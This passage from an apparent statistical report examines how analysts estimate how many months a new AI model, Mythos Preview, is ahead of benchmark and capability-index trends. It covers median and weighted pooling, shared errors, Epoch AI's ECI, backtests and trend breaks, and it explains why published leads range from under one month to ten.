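Reversing the two steps changes the answer. If the analyst first takes each benchmark's median over the three draws, the results are 3.1 months for X, 0.4 for Y and 0.2 for Z, and the median of those is 0.4. The answers differ because X has the highest lead in every draw, so the median across benchmarks is always the higher of Y and Z. Even if the true leads on Y and Z were both zero, with independent, normally distributed errors that had a standard deviation of one month, the typical median would be 0.55 months. If X were always the lowest, the bias would be downward. The bias usually shrinks as the number of benchmarks grows,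 but pools of cyber benchmarks are small.

Taking the mean instead of the median in each draw gives a headline lead of 1.2 months, because the mean depends on the size of X's lead, while the median depends only on its rank.

A formal meta-analysis would weight each benchmark by 1/v, where v is the variance of its lead across the draws. Three draws are far too few to estimate a variance. Using the estimates anyway would give X 61% of the weight, because its leads vary the least, and the pooled lead would be 2.0 months. The same nine numbers give 0.9, 1.2 or 2.0 months, depending on how they are combined.

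Weighting by precision assumes that the model's true lead is the same on every benchmark and that measured leads differ only because of error. If the true leads differ, statisticians add their variance, τ², to every v, which makes the weights more equal. If the true leads have a standard deviation of 1.4 months (τ² = 2), X's share of the weight falls to 39% and the pooled lead falls to 1.4 months. Dividing by the fitted slope can also bias the result. If a benchmark's slope is too steep by chance, a model that is ahead gets a lead that is too short and looks too precise, so short leads get too much weight.

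### The pooled cyber leads

Point Estimate pooled every cyber benchmark that had enough data for a trend and found a median lead of 0.75 months for Mythos Preview and 1.36 months for GPT-5.5. The 90th percentiles were 2.6 and 4.8 months, and the post gives no lower limits. If the medians followed a bell curve, about three in ten would be negative for each model, so neither result is good evidence that the model was ahead of the trend.

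Point Estimate pooled the two models over different sets of benchmarks, because GPT-5.5 had no score on some of them. GPT-5.5's higher pooled figure therefore doesn't show that it was further ahead. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Mythos Preview, so its lead must be about half a month shorter on any benchmark where the two tied. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview was almost exactly on the trend and GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower, so GPT-5.5 was at least half a month behind the trend there. Its higher pooled figure must come from benchmarks on which it did better than Mythos Preview, from the difference between the two sets, or from both.

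The choice of benchmarks can easily have an effect of this size. Suppose a model's leads on six benchmarks are 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 2 months, which gives a median of 0.75 months. A second model would have the same leads, but nobody has tested it on the two benchmarks where its lead would be 0, so its median is 1.5 months.

A fair comparison would use only benchmarks with scores for both models, and would subtract one model's lead from the other's within each draw. Both leads come from the same fitted line, so much of the error in the line would cancel.

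### What a median responds to

The median's main advantage is that one outlying benchmark has little effect on it. Outside the cyber field, Point Estimate found Mythos Preview roughly on the trend on OSWorld, a test of using a computer's desktop. The model was 1.2 months ahead on Humanity's Last Exam without web search, 1.6 with tools, 3 on SWE-bench Pro and 10 on the flawed SWE-bench Verified. If OSWorld counts as zero, the median of the five leads is 1.6 months and the mean is 3.2. The median would still be 1.6 if the lead on SWE-bench Verified were 100 months instead of 10. Without that benchmark, the median falls only to 1.4 months, while the mean falls to 1.5.

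The same property makes the median miss a real jump on a minority of tests. Suppose a model is 12 months ahead on two of six benchmarks and half a month ahead on the other four. The median lead is half a month. It rises to just over six months if the model is 12 months ahead on three benchmarks, and to 12 months if it is that far ahead on four.

This matters for Mythos Preview because cyber benchmarks measure different skills. Microsoft's CTI-REALM tests whether a model can turn reports about attackers into rules that detect them in computer logs. Epoch AI calls it the only explicitly defensive test among the benchmarks it collected. Much of the improvement Epoch AI found came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-bench and AISI's simulated network attacks, all of which involve breaking into something. A median across both kinds of test estimates the lead on a typical cyber benchmark, but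 people worried about a model writing exploits need the lead on exploit-writing tests, even if these are a minority.

The median gives every benchmark equal weight, which is a problem when one has only a few records. Suppose two benchmarks with long histories put a model at zero and two months ahead, both with little uncertainty. A third, with three records, puts it one month ahead, with a standard deviation of five months. The third lead falls below zero in 42% of draws and rises above two in another 42%. So in 84% of draws the median equals one of the two precise leads, and which one depends on the noisy third lead. A weighted median would help. It sorts the leads and picks the one where the running total of the weights reaches half, so an unreliable benchmark can have a small weight while outliers still have little effect.

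The median also depends on how the analyst treats tests run by the same evaluator. Point Estimate shows trend lines for six cyber tests, and AISI ran four of them: three tiers of capture-the-flag challenges and The Last Ones. The other two are CyberGym and CTI-REALM. If AISI were unusually good at getting the best out of a new model, up to four leads would rise together. Suppose a model is two months ahead on all four AISI tests and exactly on the trend on the other two. The median of the six leads is two months, but taking a median for each evaluator first, and then the median of those three, gives zero. Neither answer is obviously right, since one evaluator's tests can measure different skills, but the write-up should report a gap this large.

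### Errors that every benchmark shares

Pooling benchmarks reduces uncertainty only if their errors are independent, so that they partly cancel. Often the same few models set the records on most benchmarks. If the latest of those models was unusually strong, or came out unusually late, it tilts all their trend lines in the same direction.

Resampling each benchmark separately misses this shared error. One draw may omit the latest record on X but include it twice on Y and once on Z. The effects on the three leads then partly cancel, although the real error would affect all three at once. Matching the leads by draw number doesn't help if the draws are independent.

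Errors shared across benchmarks can make the median much less certain. Suppose each of six leads has a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of two months. If the errors are independent, the median has a standard deviation of about 0.9 months. If half of the variance is common to all six, the figure is about 1.6 months, so the uncertainty range should be 1.7 times as wide. Adding more benchmarks can't bring it below 1.4 months, because the shared error doesn't cancel. An error in the new model's release date is an extreme case because it shifts every lead, and so the median, by the full amount.

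Resampling models instead of separate records fixes this. In each draw, the program picks one list of models and uses it on every benchmark, so a model picked twice counts twice everywhere. This works badly with short series, because a benchmark with three records may lose two of them in many draws. Point Estimate's footnote doesn't mention using the same draw across benchmarks. If Point Estimate resampled each benchmark independently, its 90th percentile, 2.6 months, is probably too low.

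### Building a capability index

A capability index avoids fitting a separate trend to every benchmark. It relies on the formula that Ho and colleagues assumed for every model on every benchmark:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Only the scores are known, so a computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them.

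This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. In the invented example below, P took only an old test and S only a new one, but Q and R took both.

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | – | 1 |
| Q | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| R | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| S | – | 88% | 4 |

Let the old test have difficulty 0 and slope 1. A model's capability is then the logit of its score on that test, which is about 1 for P, 2 for Q and 3 for R. R scored 50% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty is 3. Q is one unit below that difficulty and has a logit of −2 on the new test, so the new test's slope is 2. S has a logit of 2 on the new test, so its capability is 4, one unit above the test's difficulty and three units above P.

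Real scores never fit the formula exactly, so Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared errors of the predicted scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes, so the formula does not fix the scale's zero point or unit. They set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which does not affect a lead in months.

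The fit does not use release dates, so the roughly linear rise in the best models' capabilities over time is a finding, not an assumption of the method.

The ECI applies the same formula to newer data. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch AI first corrects the scores for guessing and known errors. It found, for example, that 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's three easier tiers had errors, so it treats 57% as a perfect score there. If a model has several results on a benchmark, for instance from different amounts of thinking time, Epoch AI takes the highest. Since November 2026, a model has needed at least four corrected scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index.

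The November version is Bayesian. It produces many complete sets of plausible values for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, instead of a single best value for each. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, an analyst can count the sets in which one model is ahead of another.

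### Reading a lead from the index

The analyst fits a straight line to the index values of record-setting models and calculates the lead in the same way as for a single benchmark. Logits aren't needed because the index has no upper or lower limit. If the line is at 150 points on the release date and rises 1.2 points a month, a model with 153 points is 2.5 months ahead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, made this kind of comparison for Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 points, above an earlier trend of reasoning models.

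If the formula were exactly right, a median of leads and an index would agree, apart from random error. In practice, an index can use benchmarks that a median has to leave out, because a median needs a series of past records on each benchmark. An index needs only enough models with scores on both the new benchmark and some others, even if testers ran all those models in the same week. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which came out after Mythos Preview's announcement, could therefore enter Epoch AI's cyber index within weeks.

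Even when the new model is left out of the trend line, it still affects the estimate, because its scores help determine the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, and through them the older models' index values. A strict version would estimate the difficulties and slopes without the new model, hold them fixed, and then calculate the new model's capability.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a procedure with a similar second step. For the cyber index, it adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general ones and fits them all together. It then keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and recalculates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. To estimate the uncertainty, it resamples each model's benchmark results 2,000 times. The resulting range includes some of the uncertainty about which benchmarks a model was tested on, which Point Estimate's bootstrap leaves out. Epoch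 AI warns that its domain indices all rise at the general ECI's pace by construction, so they can't show whether cyber skills are improving faster than mathematics in the long run. They can still show a one-off jump.

### How the index weights benchmarks

In a median, every benchmark has one vote until the analyst throws it out. In the index, the weight depends on how much a score reveals about the model. Under Epoch AI's current formula, a benchmark's influence on a model's capability estimate is roughly proportional to

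α²·p(1 − p) / σ²,

where α is the benchmark's slope, p is the model's expected score and σ here stands for the typical noise in that benchmark's results. The term p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and falls towards zero at both ends, so a saturated benchmark loses influence gradually, and so does one that is far too hard.

Epoch AI's example uses two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement takes about 13 points. For a model at 145 points, ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much as WeirdML if both are equally noisy. For a model at 165, ARC-AGI is almost saturated, with an expected score of 98%, and WeirdML counts about 30% more. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that someone writing 1,000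 questions can cover a wider range of capability by mixing difficulties, but with more noise at each level.

The weights are accurate only if the assumed ceilings are. With a ceiling of 100%, Mythos Preview's 83.1% on CyberGym looks informative. If the real ceiling were 85%, the corrected score would be 98% and should get about a sixth as much weight.

Epoch AI replaces perfect scores, which its formula can't handle, with 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with 22 points for a score of 99%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identified this choice as a weakness of the new version of the index.

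New, hard benchmarks are also difficult to place on the scale. If nearly all models score close to zero, the scores show that a benchmark is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues thought their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks were probably somewhat too high. The first model to do well on such a benchmark may then get too much credit, and its lead may shrink once other models take the same test.

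The index doesn't solve the problem of related tests either. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Epoch AI's cyber index counts AISI's four tiers of challenges as four separate benchmarks.

### One dimension of ability

A single capability number predicts scores on most benchmarks reasonably well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. But Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second pattern in much the same data. Burnham called this pattern, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, "Claudiness" and it is common among Claude models.

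A single index therefore depends on which tests a model took. A Claude model with many coding scores and few vision scores will score higher on the index than one with the same skills and a balanced set of scores. When Point Estimate calculated an ECI for Mythos Preview from published results, leaving out only SWE-bench Pro lowered it by 0.9 points. Epoch AI's September trend rises 1.18 points a month, so this is about three weeks of lead. Epoch AI warns of the opposite error for highly specialised models, which can get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field.

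Developers' choices of which benchmarks to report could also bias the estimate. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported with benchmarks that none had. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which equals about two and a half months of progress at the pace the researchers estimated. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is larger than many published leads. Such a bias is a particular concern for a withheld model, because almost all its scores may come from its developer, while older models also have scores from independent testers.

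The trend itself depends on which benchmarks are included. When Ho and colleagues estimated the frontier's pace 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. A model 0.1 units above the trend line would be 2.8 months ahead at the slower pace and 1.9 months ahead at the faster one.

### Too few shared tests

Most models have not been tested on most benchmarks. The 1,324 scores in Ho and colleagues' data cover only about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers left out models with three or fewer scores. When they loosened this rule, most capability estimates stayed similar, but more models had implausibly high or low estimates.

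The link between an old benchmark and a new one is fragile when few models have taken both. In the invented example, the position of S depends entirely on Q and R. If R had scored 93% on the old test instead of 95%, its capability would be about 2.6 instead of 3. The new test would then seem easier and its slope steeper, and S would fall from about 4 to 3.2, although its own score hadn't changed. The link is weak because R was close to the top of the old test, where two percentage points correspond to a third of a logit. It would be much stronger if a dozen models had taken both tests and some had scored near 50% on each.

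Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a model's index value can also change after someone tests other models or adds a benchmark. The model's lead in months may then change even though it has no new results. Anyone who publishes a lead from the index should save a copy of the dataset and report its date.

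## Whether the fitted trends hold: backtests, changes of slope and later releases

A model's lead is informative only if the trend line predicts ordinary new records fairly accurately. If such lines typically miss by four months, a model three months ahead may be ordinary.

### Testing the line on past records

A backtest fits a trend to earlier data and compares its predictions with the scores that followed. Pimpale and colleagues did this with 38 language models and six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each forecasting method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth. They calculated the error from frontier models only.

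Their simplest method fits an S-curve directly to record scores and release dates, so it is a logit-linear trend like those used for months-ahead estimates. Its typical error (root mean square) was 12.5 percentage points. On the invented benchmark with a new record every three months, scores near 50% rise by 3.1 points a month, so an error of this size would be about four months.

The predictions improved when the researchers used the date to predict a general measure of capability, then used that measure to predict the benchmark score. Their measure was the first principal component of the models' benchmark results, a single number per model that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. They fitted a straight line to this number over time for frontier models, then an S-curve from the number to each benchmark's score. The typical error fell to 8.2 points, or about 2.6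 months at the invented benchmark's pace. When they instead used Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on people's votes between pairs of answers, the error was 9.5 points.

The two-step methods probably did better because they use more data. A single benchmark has few record scores, but the second step can use every model's score on it. This favours measuring a lead on an index rather than on one benchmark. However, some of the test periods were only two months long and contained very few frontier models, so the backtest is weak evidence about which method is best and about how well the methods forecast over longer periods.

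### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast the scores of AI agents in January 2026, a stricter test because nobody yet knew the scores. They used Arena ratings as the middle step, since many frontier models had no scores on the benchmarks needed for the principal component. A straight line followed by an S-curve is again a logit-linear trend, so the forecast errors can be converted into months.

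Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median predictions of 421 people surveyed about that year. On RE-Bench, the set of research-engineering tasks, the starting code scores 0 and the level of human experts is 1.

| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Survey median | Outcome | Outcome compared with the trend forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
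| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% | 3–4 months behind |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% | about 6 months ahead |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 | about 17 months ahead |

The figures in the last column are rough because they use the slope between each January forecast and the date when the researchers expected a higher score, such as 90% on Cybench in December 2026. The RE-Bench outcome is also based on only five of the seven tasks, and the RE-Bench forecast was based on models whose performance METR had made little effort to maximize.

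The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high partly because it assumed that models could reach 100%. Flawed problems probably slowed the rise in record scores, since OpenAI's audit found flaws in at least 16% of the problems. Epoch AI doubted that flaws had held scores down, because it put the error rate at 5–10% and the many models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems.

This old forecast predates the plateau, so it gives another way to judge Mythos Preview. Extended to April 2026, it puts the model's 93.9% about two to four months ahead of the trend instead of ten. Memorized solutions may still account for part of that lead.

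The survey's median was closer than the trend on RE-Bench but slightly further off on the other two. Its largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI inferred from the reasons some respondents gave that many had not extended the existing trend and had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

These misses are much larger than most of the published leads for Mythos Preview. But the forecasts looked up to a year ahead, while a months-ahead estimate usually extends the trend line by only a few weeks or months. The forecasts also relied mostly on models from before a change in how companies trained AI. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might improve faster than their trend.

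### The break in 2024

The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of capability to find out whether progress had sped up. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's task lengths, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2.

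The slowest-growing curve Epoch AI tested was a single straight line. Another had two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, so it could include a sudden jump and a change of slope. The others included a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. A more flexible curve almost always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process.

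The two separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models had started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several accelerating curves did almost as well, and the ranking could change when Epoch AI dropped single observations or short blocks of them. The data are good evidence of a speed-up but can't determine its exact shape, which affects any extension of the curve to a new model's release date.

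A single straight line with no break fitted WeirdML V2 best. One possible reason is that it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Another is that only about a year of its data came from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can easily train models on the results. Progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

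The backtest also makes the two-line method look easier to use than it was. Someone forecasting in the summer of 2024 could not have fitted a line to reasoning models, because they did not exist yet. Even afterwards, deciding which models to count as reasoning models was partly a matter of judgment, because reasoning, more computing power per answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) all arrived within a few months of one another. For its September 2026 update, Epoch AI counted every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, plus seven earlier ones.

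### Fitting one line across the break

In the September data, the ECI record rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for earlier models. An analyst who kept extending the earlier trend would find every later model far ahead of it. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, was about 16 months ahead of the earlier trend but 1.4 months ahead of the reasoning-model trend. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was 35 months ahead of the earlier trend and about two weeks ahead of the reasoning-model trend.

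The lead over an outdated line keeps growing even if no later model is exceptional. If the old slope is b₁ and the new one is b₂, a model exactly on the new trend gains

b₂/b₁ − 1

months of lead for every month that passes. With Epoch AI's slopes, that is about 1.2 months per month.

A single line through records from both periods has a similar but smaller error. The early, slow records flatten the line, so it is too low at the recent end. Eight models had set overall ECI records before o3 came out in April 2025, five of them before September 2024. o3 is 6.4 months ahead of a line through all eight, but a little over one month ahead of Epoch AI's reasoning line. By April 2026, most of the records came from the faster period. GPT-5.5 Pro is 2.9 months ahead of a line through all of them, compared with 2.1 months for a line through only the earlier reasoning records.

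The obvious remedy is to drop the records from before the break, but at first too few remain. When o3 came out, the reasoning series had only three records, and a line fitted to three records can be so uncertain that it puts almost no limit on the lead. An analyst in that position should report the lead both with and without the earlier records.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored predictions that he and others had made without fitting a formal trend. In the summer of 2025, he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The record was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. His prediction for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

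Todd explained that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he had often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. A line fitted across the break does the same automatically. He had also underestimated how much small gains matter at low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is 0.71 logits, which is nearly as much as a rise from 10% to 20% (0.81) and much more than a rise from 10% to 12% (0.20).

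Forecasts made with the faster trend did better. Todd had predicted that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person six hours by METR's measure. Most other forecasters had expected three hours, a level that models reached in April. In October, Todd thought his forecast was on track.

### The ECI records before and after Mythos Preview

Epoch AI's data allow a backtest of the months-ahead method. The table shows the lead of each new record among reasoning models over a line fitted only to the earlier ones. The first entry is GPT-5, whose line is fitted to five earlier records.

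| Record-setting model | Release | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.6 |

The typical miss (root mean square) is 1.2 months, so neither of the leads that Point Estimate found for Mythos Preview is unusual: 1.2 months on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.75 months for the pooled cyber estimate. Trend lines for single benchmarks probably miss by more, because the ECI averages out much of the luck in individual scores. The test is also slightly too favourable to the method, because Epoch AI calculated all the ECI values in September 2026, when later results could help it place the older models.

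Mythos Preview is not in the September dataset, so this line doesn't show its lead. The models that followed it stayed fairly close to the trend. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.3 months ahead of Epoch AI's published line, and Fable 5 was 0.45 months ahead. These leads are smaller than those in the table because Epoch AI included both models in the fit.

No model beat Fable 5 over the next two months. Claude Opus 5 came closest, with 161.6 points in July against Fable 5's 162.5. By 13 August the trend had risen to 164.5, so Fable 5's record was about 1.7 months behind the trend.

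That alone doesn't show that progress had slowed, because a record falls another month behind a rising trend every month until a new model beats it. Just before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March 2025, o1's record was two months behind the same line, but models then kept improving at the trend's pace. An analyst should compare each new record with the line on its release date and treat a long wait for the next record as a separate warning sign.

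Bogaart and colleagues scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 points in November, a level the September line does not reach until April 2027. This puts the model about five months ahead of that line, near the upper end of the range Epoch AI had calculated for the next record. Epoch AI also switched to its new method for the ECI that month, so part of the gap may come from a change in the scale.

### One point above the line

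A single high score has at least three possible explanations. The model may be an outlier, in which case later models return to the old trend line. It may mark a one-time jump, after which progress continues at the old pace from a higher level. Or it may be the first model on a steeper trend.

Suppose a capability index rises by 1.2 points a month and the latest record is exactly on the trend line. Three months later, a new model is released that is three months ahead of the trend. It scores 7.2 points above the old record, a gain that would take six months at the trend rate. All three explanations fit this result equally well, but they predict different leads for later records.

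| Explanation | New model | Record 3 months later | Record 6 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 3 months ahead | 0 | 0 |
| Step | 3 months ahead | 3 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
| New slope, twice as steep | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 9 months ahead |

More tests of the first model can't settle the question, because they only measure that model more precisely and don't show where the next one will be. Fitting a new slope to very few points is also unreliable. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic estimated that its own trend had steepened by a factor of 1.86 or 4.28, depending on which model it chose as the break.

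Random scatter makes the three cases harder to separate. With a typical miss of 1.2 months, a later record that is 1.5 months ahead could fit either an outlier or a step. A doubled slope should become visible within a few releases, because the lead grows by a month every month. If the slope has increased by only 30%, the lead grows by about nine days a month and takes ten months to reach three months. During that time, each new record can look like random scatter.

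### Evidence from models that outsiders can't test

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on an 11-week investigation with access to Anthropic's internal data. Part of the evidence was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI based largely on internal benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

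The investigation could distinguish a one-time jump from a change in slope better than public data can, because it included three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi acknowledged that the public models alone were consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos Preview and no change in pace afterwards, but he thought the internal models ruled that out. If he is right, Mythos Preview was an early model on a steeper trend for Anthropic, rather than an outlier or just a one-time jump.

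The estimate of 1.9 is quite uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

Epoch AI's public records agree better with the lower figure. A line fitted to the six reasoning records up to August 2025 rises by 14.0 points a year, and one fitted to the seven from October 2025 to June 2026 rises by 18.3, or 1.3 times as fast. The difference is about twice its standard error, but it is weak evidence of a faster trend because it depends on 13 models and a break date chosen after seeing the data. A real increase in slope would help explain why the last five records in the backtest were one month ahead on average.

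METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR also cautioned that the speed-up may be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and that an underestimate of Anthropic's earlier progress would make the recent pace look faster than it was (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

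Checking the trend with public models may also become harder. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

A steeper slope may not last, either. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, which is about twice the slope on a logarithmic scale. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of companies' spending on computing power, because they can't keep increasing that share indefinitely. If progress slows, a line fitted to the fast years will be too steep, and an ordinary new model will appear to be behind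 the trend.

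## Why estimates for one model ran from under one month to ten

Analysts can report very different leads from the same scores. The table uses the invented benchmark with a new record every three months. Each row changes only one choice in the original analysis to show how much that choice affects the lead.

| Change | Lead |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 months |
| Ceiling of 90% instead of 100% | 4.9 months |
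| Release dated two months later | 1.1 months |
| Line fitted to raw percentages | 2.8 months |
| Line fitted to the last four records only | 2.5 months |

An analyst could defend any of these choices on a real benchmark. For example, dropping the two earliest records makes the line slightly steeper, which raises its value on the release date and means each logit corresponds to less time.

Several changes together can move the model from ahead of the trend to behind it. If the analyst fits the trend to the raw percentages of the last four records and dates the release two months later, the model is 0.3 months behind. If the only change is the lower ceiling, the model is almost five months ahead.

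### The published leads

For Mythos Preview, analysts also used different benchmarks, groups of earlier models and versions of the model itself. Point Estimate calculated most of the leads below, using 7 April as the release date. The AECI (Anthropic ECI) is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

| Data | Published in 2026 | Compared with | Lead in months | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | May | all developers' records | about 0 | none given |
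| CTI-REALM-50 | May | all developers' records | about 0 | none given |
| OSWorld | May | all developers' records | about 0 | none given |
| Cyber benchmarks, pooled | May | all developers' records | 0.75 | 90% of draws at or below 2.6 |
| Public ECI, rebuilt | May | all developers' records | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | May | all developers' records | 1.2 | none given |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | May | all developers' records | 1.6 | none given |
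| AECI, converted to the public scale | May | all developers' records | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |
| Public ECI, rebuilt with other benchmarks | May | all developers' records | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | May | all developers' records | 3 | none given |
| AECI | April | Anthropic's models | about 5 | none given in months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | June | all developers, since early 2025 | 7 | 3 to 13 |
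| SWE-bench Verified | May | all developers' records | 10 | none given |

The ten-month figure comes from a long plateau on a flawed benchmark. The list of estimates is also biased slightly upwards, because it omits tests on which the model did less well. For example, Mythos Preview didn't set a record on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, and Point Estimate gave no lead for that test.

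The estimates still disagree on two points. They put the model's general capability either one to two months ahead of the trend or about five, and its cyber skills either under one month ahead or seven.

### Five months on Anthropic's index

Anthropic built the AECI with Epoch AI's method, combining Epoch's public scores with its own results on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The fit includes about 300 models. Few of them have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so an AECI value can't be compared directly with a public ECI value.

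Anthropic first published the results only as a chart. The statistical consultant who wrote *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* had to extract the values from the plot, and Point Estimate read a lead of five to seven months from it. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with a system card that gave more exact figures. A line through eight of its frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line. Its lead is

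5.8 / 13.6 × 12 ≈ 5.1 months.

The uncertainty is large, partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to test Mythos Preview properly. In its June system card for the model's successor, Mythos 5, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 158.91 points, with a 95% interval from 156.19 to 162.84. At 13.6 points a year, the interval extends 2.4 months below the score and 3.5 months above it. This uncertainty alone means the lead could be anywhere from 2.7 to 8.6 months.

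The true range is probably wider. Anthropic calculated the interval by refitting the AECI 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, leaving out a random 20% of the data produces half as much spread as a full bootstrap. If the AECI behaves similarly, the interval should be about twice as wide, and the lower end of the lead would be close to zero.

### One to two months on the public index

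Epoch AI had not published an ECI score for Mythos Preview, so Point Estimate rebuilt one in three ways.

The first estimate used Epoch AI's public code and the scores in Anthropic's system card, restricted to benchmarks in Epoch AI's index. This gave the model a score of 160.35 points, about one month ahead of the trend.

The second estimate replaced SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro and added a few benchmarks that Epoch AI leaves out. This gave 161.5 points and a lead of two months. The comparison isn't quite fair because the other models kept their scores from the original set of benchmarks.

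The third estimate converted Mythos Preview's AECI score to an ECI score. Point Estimate did this with a regression fitted to the models that have both an AECI and a public ECI score. The result was 161 points, which gave a lead of 1.6 months.

The third version is the most useful for explaining the dispute. It uses the same measurements as the five-month estimate but gives a lead of 1.6 months instead of 5.1, so the gap must come mainly from the trend line rather than from internal benchmarks. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, while Point Estimate compared it with the best models from every company.

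### Anthropic's trend and everyone's trend

Public data can show how much the comparison group matters. In Epoch AI's September dataset, nine Claude models from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6 each scored higher than every earlier Claude model. A line through those nine rises 14 points a year, about as fast as the line through all developers' reasoning records. But on 7 April, Anthropic's line is at 155.4 points and the all-developer line is at 159.5, so Anthropic's trend is about three and a half months behind.

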